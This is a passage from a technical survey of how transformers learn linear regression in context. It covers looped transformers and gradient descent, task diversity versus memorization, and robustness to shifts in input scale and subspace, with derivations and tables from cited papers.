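Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried the idea on a standard architecture with softmax attention and MLPs in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*. They looped a single GPT-2 layer with 0.79 million parameters on the 20-dimensional task of Garg and colleagues. Trained with 20 loops, it matched a 12-layer transformer with 9.48 million parameters and came close to least squares.

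The training had two unusual features. Before every loop, the network adds the original prompt $P$ to the activations $Y_t$:

$$Y_{t+1} = M_\theta(Y_t + P), \qquad Y_0 = 0 .$$

This gives the block access to the original examples at every step, as in gradient descent. The training loss also averages the error over the last 15 loops, not just the final one, which directly rewards predictions that stay accurate from loop to loop.

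On tasks with only 3 nonzero weights out of 20, the looped network did better than the larger 12-layer transformer. After 40 examples its error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0017 for the transformer and 0.0001 for the Lasso. The error for least squares was $8 \times 10^{-14}$, which is zero up to rounding. Yang and colleagues conjecture that looping favours simpler solutions, which would help when most weights are zero.

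A single looped layer needed about 20 loops to match an ordinary transformer with 8 layers, so each loop does less than half the work of an ordinary layer. This is probably because ordinary layers can specialize, whereas the looped layer has to use the same weights to bind tokens and to improve the estimate at every step. We therefore can't assume that looped and ordinary transformers use the same method.

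Probes also found that the moment vector $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights became easier to read with every loop, whereas in the 12-layer transformer they were easiest to read around layer 10 and harder afterwards. This fits a loop that keeps refining one estimate, but it doesn't show which algorithm the loop uses.

### What is the best looped linear network?

*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) works out the solution for linear attention. The layer it studies cannot change the inputs. The layer has a matrix $A$, which sets the attention weights between inputs, and a vector $u$, which lets the inputs enter the target slots. The inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the hidden weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$.

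At the global minimum of the training loss, $u$ is zero, by the same sign-flip argument as for a single layer, and $A$ is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$. The $L$ loops therefore carry out $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. In Ott's summary of the theorem, the learned block "necessarily" runs $L$ such steps. But the restricted architecture already ensures most of this, as it did for the networks of Ahn and colleagues, and the theorem adds the choice of preconditioner.

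Gatmiry and colleagues also proved that training gets close to this minimum, the kind of result that was missing for several layers with separate weights. The loss is not convex in $A$, but while it is well above its minimum, the gradient cannot be small:

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(A)\|^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{16}\, \mathcal{L}(A)^{(2L-1)/L}.$$

The proof assumes gradient flow, isotropic inputs ($\Sigma = I$) and $u$ fixed at zero.

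The description of the minimum also requires $8Ld^2/\sqrt n \le 2^{-2L}$, which for 10 dimensions and 5 loops means about 17 trillion examples per task. In the paper's experiments, training reached nearly the predicted matrix even with fewer examples than dimensions, so the requirement probably comes from the proof technique. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) also criticizes the bound on the final loss, which it gives, up to constants, as $d^{5/2} L\, 4^L/\sqrt n$. This is larger than the loss of a single gradient step for every $n$, $d$ and $L$. For 1,000 examples, 10 dimensions and 2 loops, the bound is 320, while always predicting zero has a loss of only 10. The 2025 paper proves a sharper result in which the number of examples need only be proportional to $d$, apart from logarithmic factors, and two or more loops beat one layer.

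### Tasks with different eigenvalues

When all tasks share one covariance, a fixed preconditioner is nearly enough. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, therefore let the covariance vary between tasks, with eigenvalues in a range whose largest value is $\kappa$ times its smallest. If the layers cannot change the inputs, a transformer with separate weights for each layer can solve the regression in about $\sqrt\kappa$ layers using Chebyshev iteration, whose steps differ from layer to layer. Repeating one gradient step takes about $\kappa$ loops. For $\kappa = 100$, that is roughly 10 layers versus 100 loops, up to constant factors. If the layers can change the inputs, about $\log\kappa$ layers suffice, and the looped Newton-Schulz construction achieves this.

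But networks with separate weights can fit the training covariances too closely. Suppose that the eigenvalues in a task all equal the same number $s$, and that $s$ is either 1 or 8 in training. Two layers with step sizes 1 and 1/8 have zero loss, because the first solves every task with $s = 1$ and the second solves the rest. If two loops must share one step size, the best value is $3/17$. The table gives the size of the remaining weight error, as a percentage of its starting size:

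| Eigenvalue $s$ of the new task | Two layers, separate steps | Two loops, shared step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 0% | 68% |
| 2 | 75% | 42% |
| 4 | 150% | 9% |
| 6 | 125% | 0.3% |
| 8 (in training) | 0% | 17% |

The separate steps are perfect on the training values but worse than no learning at $s = 4$. The shared step performs only moderately well in training, but running more loops improves it across the whole range. Its error at $s = 1$ falls to 14 per cent after ten loops.

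Gatmiry and colleagues proved that this problem grows exponentially with depth. For some training distributions, an untied network can have zero training loss and still fail after a distribution shift that is exponentially small in the number of layers. A looped network is safe within the training range if the training tasks include large eigenvalues in every direction, since training on these tasks keeps it from taking steps that are too long. In experiments with 10 dimensions and 20 examples, the researchers trained both kinds of network on 2, 5 or 9 values of $s$ between 1 and 8 and then tested them on nearby values. The looped networks were more robust each time, and their advantage was largest with only 2 training values.

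They also proved that if the loss of such a network falls at every layer for every possible covariance, all its layers must have the same weights. The converse holds only in a weaker form. For a given covariance, a looped network's loss eventually either keeps falling or keeps rising, and it rises if the step size is too large.

### Writing out the weights one estimate at a time

A language model also reuses all its weights for each new token it writes. In chain of thought, it writes intermediate results before its answer, so later tokens can build on earlier ones. The 2025 chain-of-thought paper applies this to a single linear attention layer that has to output the regression weights. Without intermediate results, the best such layer takes one gradient step of size $n/(n+d+1)$, the same as for predicting a target.

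With intermediate steps, it writes a sequence of estimates $\hat w_1, \hat w_2, \dots$, each in its own token. The attention score between example $i$ and the latest estimate is $x_i^\top \hat w_t - y_i$, the current error on that example. The value vector is a multiple of $x_i$, so the layer computes

$$\hat w_{t+1} = \hat w_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (x_i^\top \hat w_t - y_i)\, x_i ,$$

which is exactly a gradient step. Unlike the linear attention networks of earlier sections, this one stores the weight vector explicitly.

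Training provably reaches approximately this solution, but the training sequences contain the successive estimates of gradient descent, and the loss measures how well the network reproduces each one. The result therefore shows that a transformer can learn gradient descent from worked examples. In this section's other experiments, the network is trained only on the correct targets. The proof also assumes that all irrelevant weights start at zero.

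At test time the network continues from its own slightly wrong estimates, but the paper proves that the errors don't build up and that the network can usefully write more steps than it was trained on. This also holds for a new input covariance, provided that $\eta$ times each of its eigenvalues lies between 0 and 2, the usual stability limits of gradient descent, and not too close to either.

### Running the loop for longer than in training

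On noiseless data a true solver can keep lowering the error until rounding stops it. (With noise the test is less clear, since even gradient descent can do worse with more steps once it starts to fit the noise.) The results for looped networks on noiseless regression are mixed:

| Network | Loops in training | Effect of extra loops |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues | 1 | Error grows, unless one shortens the step |
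| Linear attention, Gatmiry and colleagues | 2 or 5 | Error keeps falling |
| GPT-2 layer, Yang and colleagues | 20, scoring the last 10 | Error grows |
| GPT-2 layer, Yang and colleagues | 20, scoring the last 15 | Error stays level |
| GPT-2 layer, Yang and colleagues | 30 | Error stays level |

Without the repeated addition of the prompt, the GPT-2 layer's error grew soon after the trained number of loops.

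In the linear networks, training with more loops makes the learned step less likely to increase the error when repeated. If a task has $\eta\lambda = 2.2$ in some direction, one loop multiplies the squared error in that direction by 1.44, and five loops multiply it by 6.2. This means the training loss penalizes long steps much more in a network that loops five times. Training with more loops also makes the GPT-2 layers safer to repeat, although nobody has shown that their loops are gradient steps.

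The networks of Gatmiry and colleagues are the clearest success. Those trained with only 2 or 5 loops kept improving when run for more, up to the most loops tested, even when the inputs had a different covariance than in training. However, each loop in these networks is a preconditioned gradient step by design, so extra loops could fail to help only if training had found a bad preconditioner.

The GPT-2 layer had more freedom, and its result is less favourable. Its error levels off before the last trained loop and stays above that of least squares, so the loop converges to a slightly wrong fixed point. Yang and colleagues conclude that the network emulates an iterative method only on its training distribution. When they tripled the inputs, the network did worse than the ordinary transformer. Tripling the inputs multiplies every eigenvalue by nine, so gradient descent with a fixed step size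 would also fail, and this result alone doesn't rule out that method.

Looped transformers also show limits on other tasks. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that extra loops can help only within a finite window when the task is to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. It also cites a 2026 proof by Wu and colleagues that a looped linear transformer with layer normalization learns the power method, which finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector by repeated multiplication, and that extra loops run more of its iterations. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that some looped networks trained on binary addition remain accurate on numbers much longer than those in training, while others with the same design fail soon beyond the training range. A single successful run is therefore weak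 evidence that looping leads to an iterative algorithm, and the regression experiments need to be checked across random seeds too.

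## When does a transformer learn a general method instead of memorizing its training tasks?

Most of the networks described so far received a new random weight vector with every training sequence, so there was no list of tasks to memorize. If the sequences instead come from a fixed list of weight vectors, a network can also predict well by inferring which one produced the examples. Transformers trained on a short list do this, and they predict badly on tasks outside it. With a long list, the same architecture learns to predict like ridge regression. With a list of intermediate length, its predictions first approach ridge regression during training and later move away from it.

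### Two predictors for the same data

Suppose that the list contains $M$ weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, all equally likely, and that the targets carry noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The prediction with the lowest expected error on such sequences is $\hat w_{\text{mem}}^\top x_q$, where

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\, w^{(m)}, \qquad p_m = \frac{\exp\big(-\|y - Xw^{(m)}\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(-\|y - Xw^{(l)}\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)} .$$

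Each $p_m$ is the probability of task $m$ given the examples. The literature calls this predictor the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. "Memorizing predictor" is a clearer name, because it uses the whole list of training tasks. The general alternative is ridge regression, $\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$. Its penalty, $\sigma^2$, suits tasks drawn from a standard normal distribution. Ridge regression does not use the list, so it works equally well on listed tasks and on new ones from the same distribution.

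Take one input dimension, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and a list of two weights, 1 and −1. Every example in the table has input 1 and happens to have no noise:

| True weight | Examples | Memorizing predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (on the list) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 (new) | 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 (new) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

One example is enough to identify the listed task, so the memorizing predictor is almost exact on that task, while ridge regression still shrinks its estimate. On the new task, more examples make the memorizing predictor worse because they push the probability of the nearest listed weight towards 1.

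Both formulas depend on the examples only through $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. (Expanding the square in the exponent also gives $y^\top y$, which cancels.) Finding the moment vector $X^\top y$ with a probe, as Akyürek and colleagues did, therefore can't show whether a network has memorized its tasks.

### How many tasks does it take?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained GPT-2-type transformers on lists of up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) tasks. The problems had 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and noise of variance 0.25. The main network had 8 layers and vectors of length 128, and was trained on 128 million sequences, each with fresh inputs and noise.

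With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error on listed tasks closely matched that of the memorizing predictor, and its error on new tasks was far above that of ridge regression. As the number of tasks grew beyond 64, its predictions gradually moved towards those of ridge regression. On weight vectors halfway between two listed ones, the network did no better than the memorizing predictor with 32 tasks, did better but fell short of ridge regression with 1,024, and matched ridge regression with 32,768.

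A gradual change might only mean that longer lists of tasks take longer to memorize. If so, more training on the same list should bring a network closer to the memorizing predictor. Raventós and colleagues tested this by using larger batches to train on two and four times as many sequences from each list. With up to $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384), the extra sequences did bring the predictions closer to the memorizing predictor. From $2^{15}$ tasks (32,768), they brought the predictions closer to ridge regression instead, on both listed and new tasks. Raventós and colleagues define the threshold as the number of tasks at which this reversal occurs. It was the same when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size.

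Above the threshold, a network could still have reached a lower training loss by memorizing the tasks. On average, the examples carry $\tfrac12 \log_2 \det(I + X^\top X/\sigma^2)$ bits of information about standard normal weights. In this set-up that is roughly 16 bits after nine examples, and picking out one of 32,768 tasks takes 15 bits. A network that had memorized the list could therefore predict the last few targets with almost no error beyond the noise, while ridge regression still adds an error about as large as the noise after 15 examples. Raventós and colleagues found that their networks had a higher loss on the training tasks than the memorizing predictor.

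Raventós and colleagues also tested a smoothed version of the memorizing predictor, which replaces each listed weight vector with a small Gaussian cloud. The network still beat this predictor, even though they chose the width of the clouds to suit new tasks, so imprecise memorizing doesn't explain the results.

For a smaller architecture, they also averaged the weights of a network trained on a finite list of tasks with those of a network trained on unlimited tasks. With more than about $2^{13}$ tasks in the list, the averaged network had almost the same training loss as the two originals. With fewer tasks, its loss rose sharply. This suggests that networks trained on long lists reach the same kind of solution as networks that never see a task twice. However, the networks shared their initial weights, inputs and noise, which makes such agreement more likely.

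### What sets the threshold?

Raventós and colleagues used a larger network, kept the signal-to-noise ratio fixed, and found that the threshold rose from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. This linear growth is slower than the growth in the number of weight vectors needed to cover the space evenly, which is exponential in the dimension.

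Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived linear growth for a single linear attention layer. They let the dimension $d$ go to infinity while the number of tasks and the number of examples grow in proportion to $d$ and the number of training sequences grows in proportion to $d^2$. Their measure of memorizing is the error on new tasks minus the error on listed ones. Without noise, and with long sequences and plenty of training data, this gap is

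$$1 - \frac{M}{d} \ \text{ for } M < d, \qquad 0 \ \text{ for } M > d ,$$

as a fraction of the error of always predicting zero.

A short argument gives the same result. With long noiseless sequences, the averaged gradient is proportional to $w$, so the layer predicts $x_q^\top B^\top w$ for some learned matrix $B$, up to a constant. To fit the training tasks, $B^\top$ must leave each of the $M$ training vectors unchanged, but if $M < d$, these vectors don't span the whole space, so more than one matrix fits. Lu and colleagues train with a vanishingly small penalty on the weights, which selects the smallest such matrix, the projection onto the span of the training vectors. On a new task, the layer drops the part of $w$ outside that span, which on average accounts for a fraction $1 - M/d$ of the squared length of $w$.

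A linear attention layer can specialize to its training tasks and still take a preconditioned gradient step, because the specialization is in the preconditioner. Showing that such a layer runs gradient descent therefore doesn't show that it has learned a general method.

The theory also explains why the threshold can be much lower than the number of tasks needed to fill the space. The layer only has to learn which directions the weights can point in, and $d$ tasks are enough for that. For finite sequences, Lu and colleagues find that the gap shrinks in proportion to $d/M$ once $M$ is large, while the memorizing predictor needs a number of tasks exponential in $d$ to do well on new ones.

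Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, measure diversity by how many different directions the groups of training tasks cover, instead of by the number of tasks. They prove that more diversity improves generalization in linear attention and shortens the initial plateau, during which the loss hardly falls. They also report that it speeds up training in GPT-2. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), also theoretical, studies targets that depend on one projection of the input. In 24 dimensions, increasing the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new ones.

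The linear theory predicts how the number of tasks needed for the transition grows with dimension, but not its actual value. For 8 dimensions it predicts a transition at 8 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found one at about 23,000. This is likely because a linear layer can't store more than $d$ separate tasks, so it can't approach the memorizing predictor. A deep transformer with MLPs can approach it, and its threshold depends on when it stops doing so.

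The size of the network should then matter, and in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues it did, up to a point. A network with half the layers and half the vector length of the main network has about an eighth of its weights. Its threshold was also about an eighth as high, at about $2^{11.5}$ tasks, or 2,900. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold. Widening the main network had no effect, however, so storage can't be the only limit. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

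### Ridge regression as a temporary solution

Panwar and colleagues noticed in 2023 that, for medium-length lists, the error on new tasks first fell during training and then rose. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this "transient ridge" in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, again in 8 dimensions with 16 examples but with half the noise variance. Each longer list contained all the shorter ones, so they could compare every network on the same task.

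The table gives the step at which each network's error on new tasks was lowest, and the predictor it resembled at the end:

| Tasks on the list | Step with lowest error on new tasks | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorizing predictor |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorizing predictor |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorizing predictor |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing predictor |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
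| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge regression |
| New task every time | 150,000 | Ridge regression |

A network trained on 128 tasks came close to ridge regression after a tenth of its training, then moved toward the memorizing predictor for the rest. Networks trained on the fewest tasks moved directly to the memorizing predictor.

Carroll and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, on the outputs of all the networks throughout training. The analysis used no information about either predictor, but its second direction separated ridge regression from the memorizing predictor. A network's path to the memorizing predictor bends more towards ridge regression when the list is longer. Carroll and colleagues point out that such analyses can produce curved paths even from random walks, so they rely on its agreement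 with the error on new tasks.

The threshold for the network of Carroll and colleagues lies between 128 and 362 tasks, compared with about 23,000 for the main network of Raventós and colleagues, although the dimension was the same and the number of training sequences was similar. Part of the difference may come from the definitions, since one threshold is defined by a reversal under extra training and the other by the result at the end of a single run. Carroll and colleagues' network also has more weights, which is evidence against storage capacity being the main limit. However, it has only two layers, and greater depth raised the threshold in the earlier experiments. Whatever the cause, no fixed number of tasks guarantees a general method.

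### Loss against complexity

The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, so it needs explaining why networks approach ridge regression at all. Panwar and colleagues suggested a bias towards simple solutions. Carroll and colleagues add that the strength of this bias changes during training, and they borrow the argument from Bayesian statistics. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the extra loss of the ridge solution and $\Delta\lambda$ the extra complexity of the memorizing one. After $n$ training samples, a Bayesian learner favours the ridge solution as long as, roughly,

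$$\Delta\lambda \, \log n > n\, \Delta\ell .$$

The right side grows faster, so the transformer eventually switches to the memorizing solution. With $\Delta\lambda = 20$, the switch comes at about 20,000 samples if $\Delta\ell = 0.01$ and at about 250,000 if $\Delta\ell = 0.001$. A longer list of training tasks makes $\Delta\ell$ smaller, because a long random list resembles the distribution it came from, and it should make $\Delta\lambda$ larger, because there is more to store. Both effects delay the switch.

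To measure complexity, Carroll and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient, which reflects a network's effective number of parameters, based on how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) had already used it to divide the training of regression transformers and small language models into stages. For networks that ended at the memorizing predictor, the coefficient rose with the number of training tasks and passed that of the ridge solution at about the number where the detour first appears. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly stopped rising, which may mean that these networks had only partly memorized their tasks.

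Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a formula that predicts outputs. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two predictors. After $N$ training steps, the log-odds of the memorizing predictor against the general one are

$$\gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(M) - C(M) ,$$

where $\Delta L$ is its advantage in training loss. $C$ is its extra complexity, which they estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and then raising the compressed sizes to a power $\beta$. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to each set of training runs. For linear regression, the formula explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' predictions. In networks with wider MLPs the fitted $\beta$ was smaller, so complexity counted for less and memorizing persisted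 with longer lists.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time of the change, $N^* = (C/\gamma\Delta L)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling $C/\Delta L$ would make $N^*$ four times as large. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that $N^*$ grows faster than the number of tasks in a simpler problem, where a network is shown coloured balls from one of $M$ urns and predicts the next colour. Raventós and colleagues had found that the step of closest approach to ridge regression grows only like $M^{0.47}$. The two results need not conflict, since the step of closest approach is when the predictions start to move away from those of ridge regression, and $N^*$ is when they are halfway to those of the memorizing predictor.

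Researchers disagree about whether a network trained on a long list of tasks eventually memorizes them. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, networks kept getting closer to ridge regression, even small ones trained four times as long. They conclude that the learning dynamics differ above and below the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that any finite list eventually leads to memorizing, but that this can take longer than any practical training run. In their urn problem, predictions drifted slowly towards the memorizing predictor even with many tasks.

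The regression data are inconclusive. In the table above, the network with 512 tasks had its lowest error on new tasks at step 34,400 of 150,000, so it may have drifted slowly after that. The network with 1,024 tasks showed no sign of drift. Carroll and colleagues give three possible reasons why some networks stay with ridge regression: limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to change late in training. They reach no firm conclusion. Work on other models shows a similar dependence on the number of tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found memorizing and generalizing phases in transformers trained on Markov chains.

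### What this means for gradient descent

Anyone who claims that transformers learn gradient descent has to say how many distinct tasks the training data contained and how long training lasted. The 128-task network of Carroll and colleagues made predictions close to those of ridge regression at step 14,700, but at step 150,000 its predictions resembled a lookup among stored tasks. The experiments that found GD++ or a Newton-like rate drew a new task for every sequence, so they show what networks learn when memorizing isn't possible.

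The result of Garg and colleagues also looks less secure. Their transformer did well on new tasks after training on only 10,000 weight vectors in 20 dimensions. At 2,000 tasks per dimension, the threshold would be about 40,000, so longer training might have moved the network towards memorizing its training tasks. This is a guess, since their data had no noise and the threshold varies so much between architectures.

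Training on many tasks makes a transformer more likely to learn a general method, but these studies compared only predictions, so they don't show which method the network uses.

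## Does the learned method survive a change in the data?

Least squares recovers the weights from any noiseless examples that cover every direction, whatever the size or covariance of the inputs. A transformer that runs least squares should therefore keep working when the data changes after training. But trained transformers mostly make larger errors on larger inputs, unfamiliar input directions and larger targets. This rules out exact least squares as a general method. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent, which also fails on larger inputs if its step size is fixed.

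Garg and colleagues concluded in 2022 that their transformer could learn linear functions "very different from those seen during training". Their test used new weight vectors, but it drew both the weights and the inputs from the same normal distributions as in training. The experiments in this section change those distributions.

### What each algorithm should do

Multiplying every input by $c$ multiplies every eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ by $c^2$. A new input covariance changes the eigenvalues unevenly or gives small eigenvalues to directions that had large ones. Multiplying the hidden weights by a constant multiplies the noiseless targets by the same constant and does not change the eigenvalues.

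Gradient descent reduces the error along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ only if the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ from the first section lies between −1 and 1, which means

$$0 < \eta\lambda < 2 .$$

A transformer that runs gradient descent stores the step size $\eta$ in its weights, so $\eta$ stays the same when the inputs are scaled up by a factor $c$. The condition for convergence then becomes $\eta\lambda c^2 < 2$. If the step size was ideal in training, with $\eta\lambda = 1$, the method diverges once $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

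Bordelon and colleagues derived the resulting loss for linear attention networks of any depth. A network with $L$ layers that always trains on inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ learns the preconditioner $\Sigma^{-1}$. On inputs with covariance $\Sigma'$, each layer multiplies the weight error by $I - \Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'$. If the inputs are simply $c$ times larger, the squared error left after $L$ layers is $(1-c^2)^{2L}$, as a fraction of the error of always predicting zero:

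| Input scale $c$ | 1 layer | 5 layers | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 59,049 | 0 |

Extra layers repair a small change of scale and make a large one much worse. Smaller inputs only slow the method down.

Other iterative methods have the same weakness if they use stored settings. The Newton-Schulz iteration that starts from $\alpha X^\top X$ needs $\alpha\lambda^2$ to stay below 2, and scaling the inputs by $c$ multiplies that quantity by $c^4$, so it tolerates even less scaling. Conjugate gradient calculates its step sizes from the examples, so it would adapt to the larger inputs. Testing on larger inputs therefore distinguishes methods that adapt their steps to the examples from methods with fixed steps, but not gradient descent from Newton-Schulz.

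Another test is to scale up the targets. For fixed inputs, least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero, GD++ and Newton-Schulz all predict a fixed weighted sum of the targets. Multiplying every target by 10 therefore multiplies the prediction by 10 and the squared error by 100, so the error relative to the size of the targets stays the same. Conjugate gradient's predictions and errors scale the same way. If a network's relative error rises on larger targets, it isn't running an exact version of any of these methods.

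### Shifts that one linear layer tolerates

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer that kept matching one gradient step when they rescaled the inputs or the hidden weights. Both the layer and the gradient step got worse quickly outside the training range, which the researchers attributed to the step size they had tuned for that range.

We can calculate how quickly. For standard normal inputs, the best single step has size $\eta = n/(n+d+1)$. If the inputs are then scaled by $c$, the error that remains is

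$$1 - \eta c^2 (2 - c^2),$$

as a fraction of the error of always predicting zero. For any number of examples and dimensions, the layer is worse than no prediction once $c$ exceeds 1.41. With 10 examples in 10 dimensions, the error is 0.52 at the training scale and 4.8 when the inputs double.

The layer fails the test for least squares because it runs gradient descent, so this failure is part of the evidence for gradient descent. The match on larger weights adds little evidence, since the best layer is linear in the targets and its squared error must grow with the square of the weights' size.

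Zhang and colleagues worked out which other changes this layer tolerates. They distinguished three kinds:

- In a task shift, the targets follow a different rule. The layer copes with any weight vector and with noisy targets. If the targets are nonlinear, its predictions approach those of the best linear model.
- In a query shift, the query comes from a different distribution than the examples. The layer copes with this too.
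- In a covariate shift, the examples' inputs have a different distribution than in training. Here the layer fails. If all inputs are $c$ times larger, its predictions are about $c^2$ times too large.

The first two results require long sequences in both training and testing. In-context averages of $x_i x_i^\top$ are then close to the input covariance, and the preconditioner learned in training cancels that covariance unless there is a covariate shift.

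*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) reaches similar conclusions for linear attention and an approximate form of softmax attention, finding that the effects of a new weight distribution or noise level fade as the number of examples grows. It also finds that a shift in the mean of the inputs affects linear attention but not the softmax version, which subtracts the average input. A mean of length 2 raises the eigenvalue along its direction from 1 to 5, so a linear layer with a step of 1 moves five times as far as it should in that direction. Subtracting the mean brings the eigenvalue back to 1.

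### Standard transformers on larger inputs

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2-type transformers in 20 dimensions. They trained some on inputs with identity covariance, and others on inputs whose variances they drew anew for each task from an exponential distribution with mean 1. At test time they multiplied the variances by 1, 4 or 9, which scales the inputs by 1, 2 or 3.

The networks trained on data with identity covariance handled uneven variances at the original scale, where a single linear layer fails, but they failed when the variances were 4 or 9 times larger. The largest of the 20 variances averages about 3.6 at the original scale and about 14 at 4 times that scale, so the networks tolerated a moderate spread but not eigenvalues of 14 or more. Even a method with fixed step sizes should tolerate some spread, because random samples already have uneven eigenvalues. With 40 standard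 normal examples in 20 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$ averages about 2.6.

The error also jumped when sequences were longer than those in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect the positional encodings are the cause, because training never updates the encodings of positions it doesn't reach. So a network can fail on new data for a reason unrelated to its regression method.

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested a wider range of scales. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer on standard normal inputs in 20 dimensions, then multiplied the test inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. The errors of least squares and ridge regression stayed almost constant, while the transformer's error grew rapidly.

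They conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how transformers generalize. The scale test shows that the transformer doesn't run least squares for all inputs, but it doesn't rule out gradient descent, which with stored step sizes would also do badly at a scale of 2, and far worse at 10. To test gradient descent, one has to compare the network's error at each scale with that of gradient descent whose step sizes suit the original scale, as von Oswald and colleagues did.

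### Unfamiliar directions

In their main experiment, Hill and colleagues restricted the training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space. They then tested the network on inputs from that subspace, from the 10 directions perpendicular to it, and from the full space. The network predicted well on the training subspace and badly on the other two. When they blended inputs from the training subspace with perpendicular ones, the error rose gradually with the perpendicular share.

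The network's method also isn't exactly least squares on the familiar part of each input with the rest dropped. Hill and colleagues tested this by running least squares on the projected inputs with the original targets, and the errors differed from the transformer's.

This result is hard to interpret as evidence about the algorithm. Training doesn't reward the network for reading the other 10 directions correctly, so it can map them to almost anything. Even a network that ran perfect gradient descent on the output of its first layer would fail this test, because that layer would scramble the new directions before gradient descent began. The experiment does show that the network has no general procedure for vectors of 20 numbers.

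A second version restricted the hidden weights instead of the inputs, and the results were nearly the same. Here good training should produce this failure, because if the weights always lie in a known 10-dimensional subspace, the best predictor runs least squares on the 10 matching components of each input and needs only 10 examples. The networks seemed to exploit this restriction. After training on subspaces of 5, 10 or 15 dimensions, their errors levelled off after 5, 10 or 15 examples respectively, whereas ordinary least squares would need 20. The part of the implied weight vector inside the training subspace was also about nine times as long as the part outside it.

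This best predictor must do badly on weights from the perpendicular subspace, because it fits the targets using input components that are unrelated to them. After 40 examples, its error is about a third larger than that of always predicting zero. The network's failure is therefore evidence that it learned a method fitted to its training tasks, as the networks trained on short task lists did, but that method could be least squares on a subspace.

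### The spectral signature of familiar inputs

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of the shift inside the network. For each sequence, they collected the activation vectors at the 41 input positions just before the final output map and computed their singular vectors, the directions along which the activations are largest.

On familiar sequences, two directions dominated, and they were almost the same in every sequence. On unfamiliar ones, the activations spread over more directions, which varied from sequence to sequence. Hill and colleagues call the two stable directions a spectral signature. To turn it into a detector, they measured how closely each sequence's top two directions matched a reference pair, then drew a region that should contain 95 per cent of familiar sequences:

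| Network's training inputs | Familiar-subspace sequences in the region | Perpendicular-subspace sequences in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 10-dimensional subspace | 94% | 19% |
| All 20 dimensions | 91% | 93% |

The second row is a useful control. Inputs from the perpendicular subspace look unusual only to the network that never trained on them.

The signature also relates to the error. Across familiar and perpendicular sequences together, a closer match went with a lower loss (correlation −0.56). This accounts for about 31 per cent of the variance in loss, and part of the correlation probably reflects the difference between the two groups, since the paper pools them. A correlation within each group would be better evidence that the signature predicts errors.

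The finding gives a way to identify unfamiliar data, but little information about the algorithm. A linear map reads the network's output, a single number, from these activations, so a trained network needs few directions at this point. In the restricted network, projecting the activations onto the two reference directions changed the predictions by a mean square of 0.195, compared with a target variance of 10. Gradient descent, Newton-Schulz and a lookup could all end with their answer stored along one fixed direction. Activations from the middle layers, where the methods differ, would be more useful.

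### Larger targets and numerical precision

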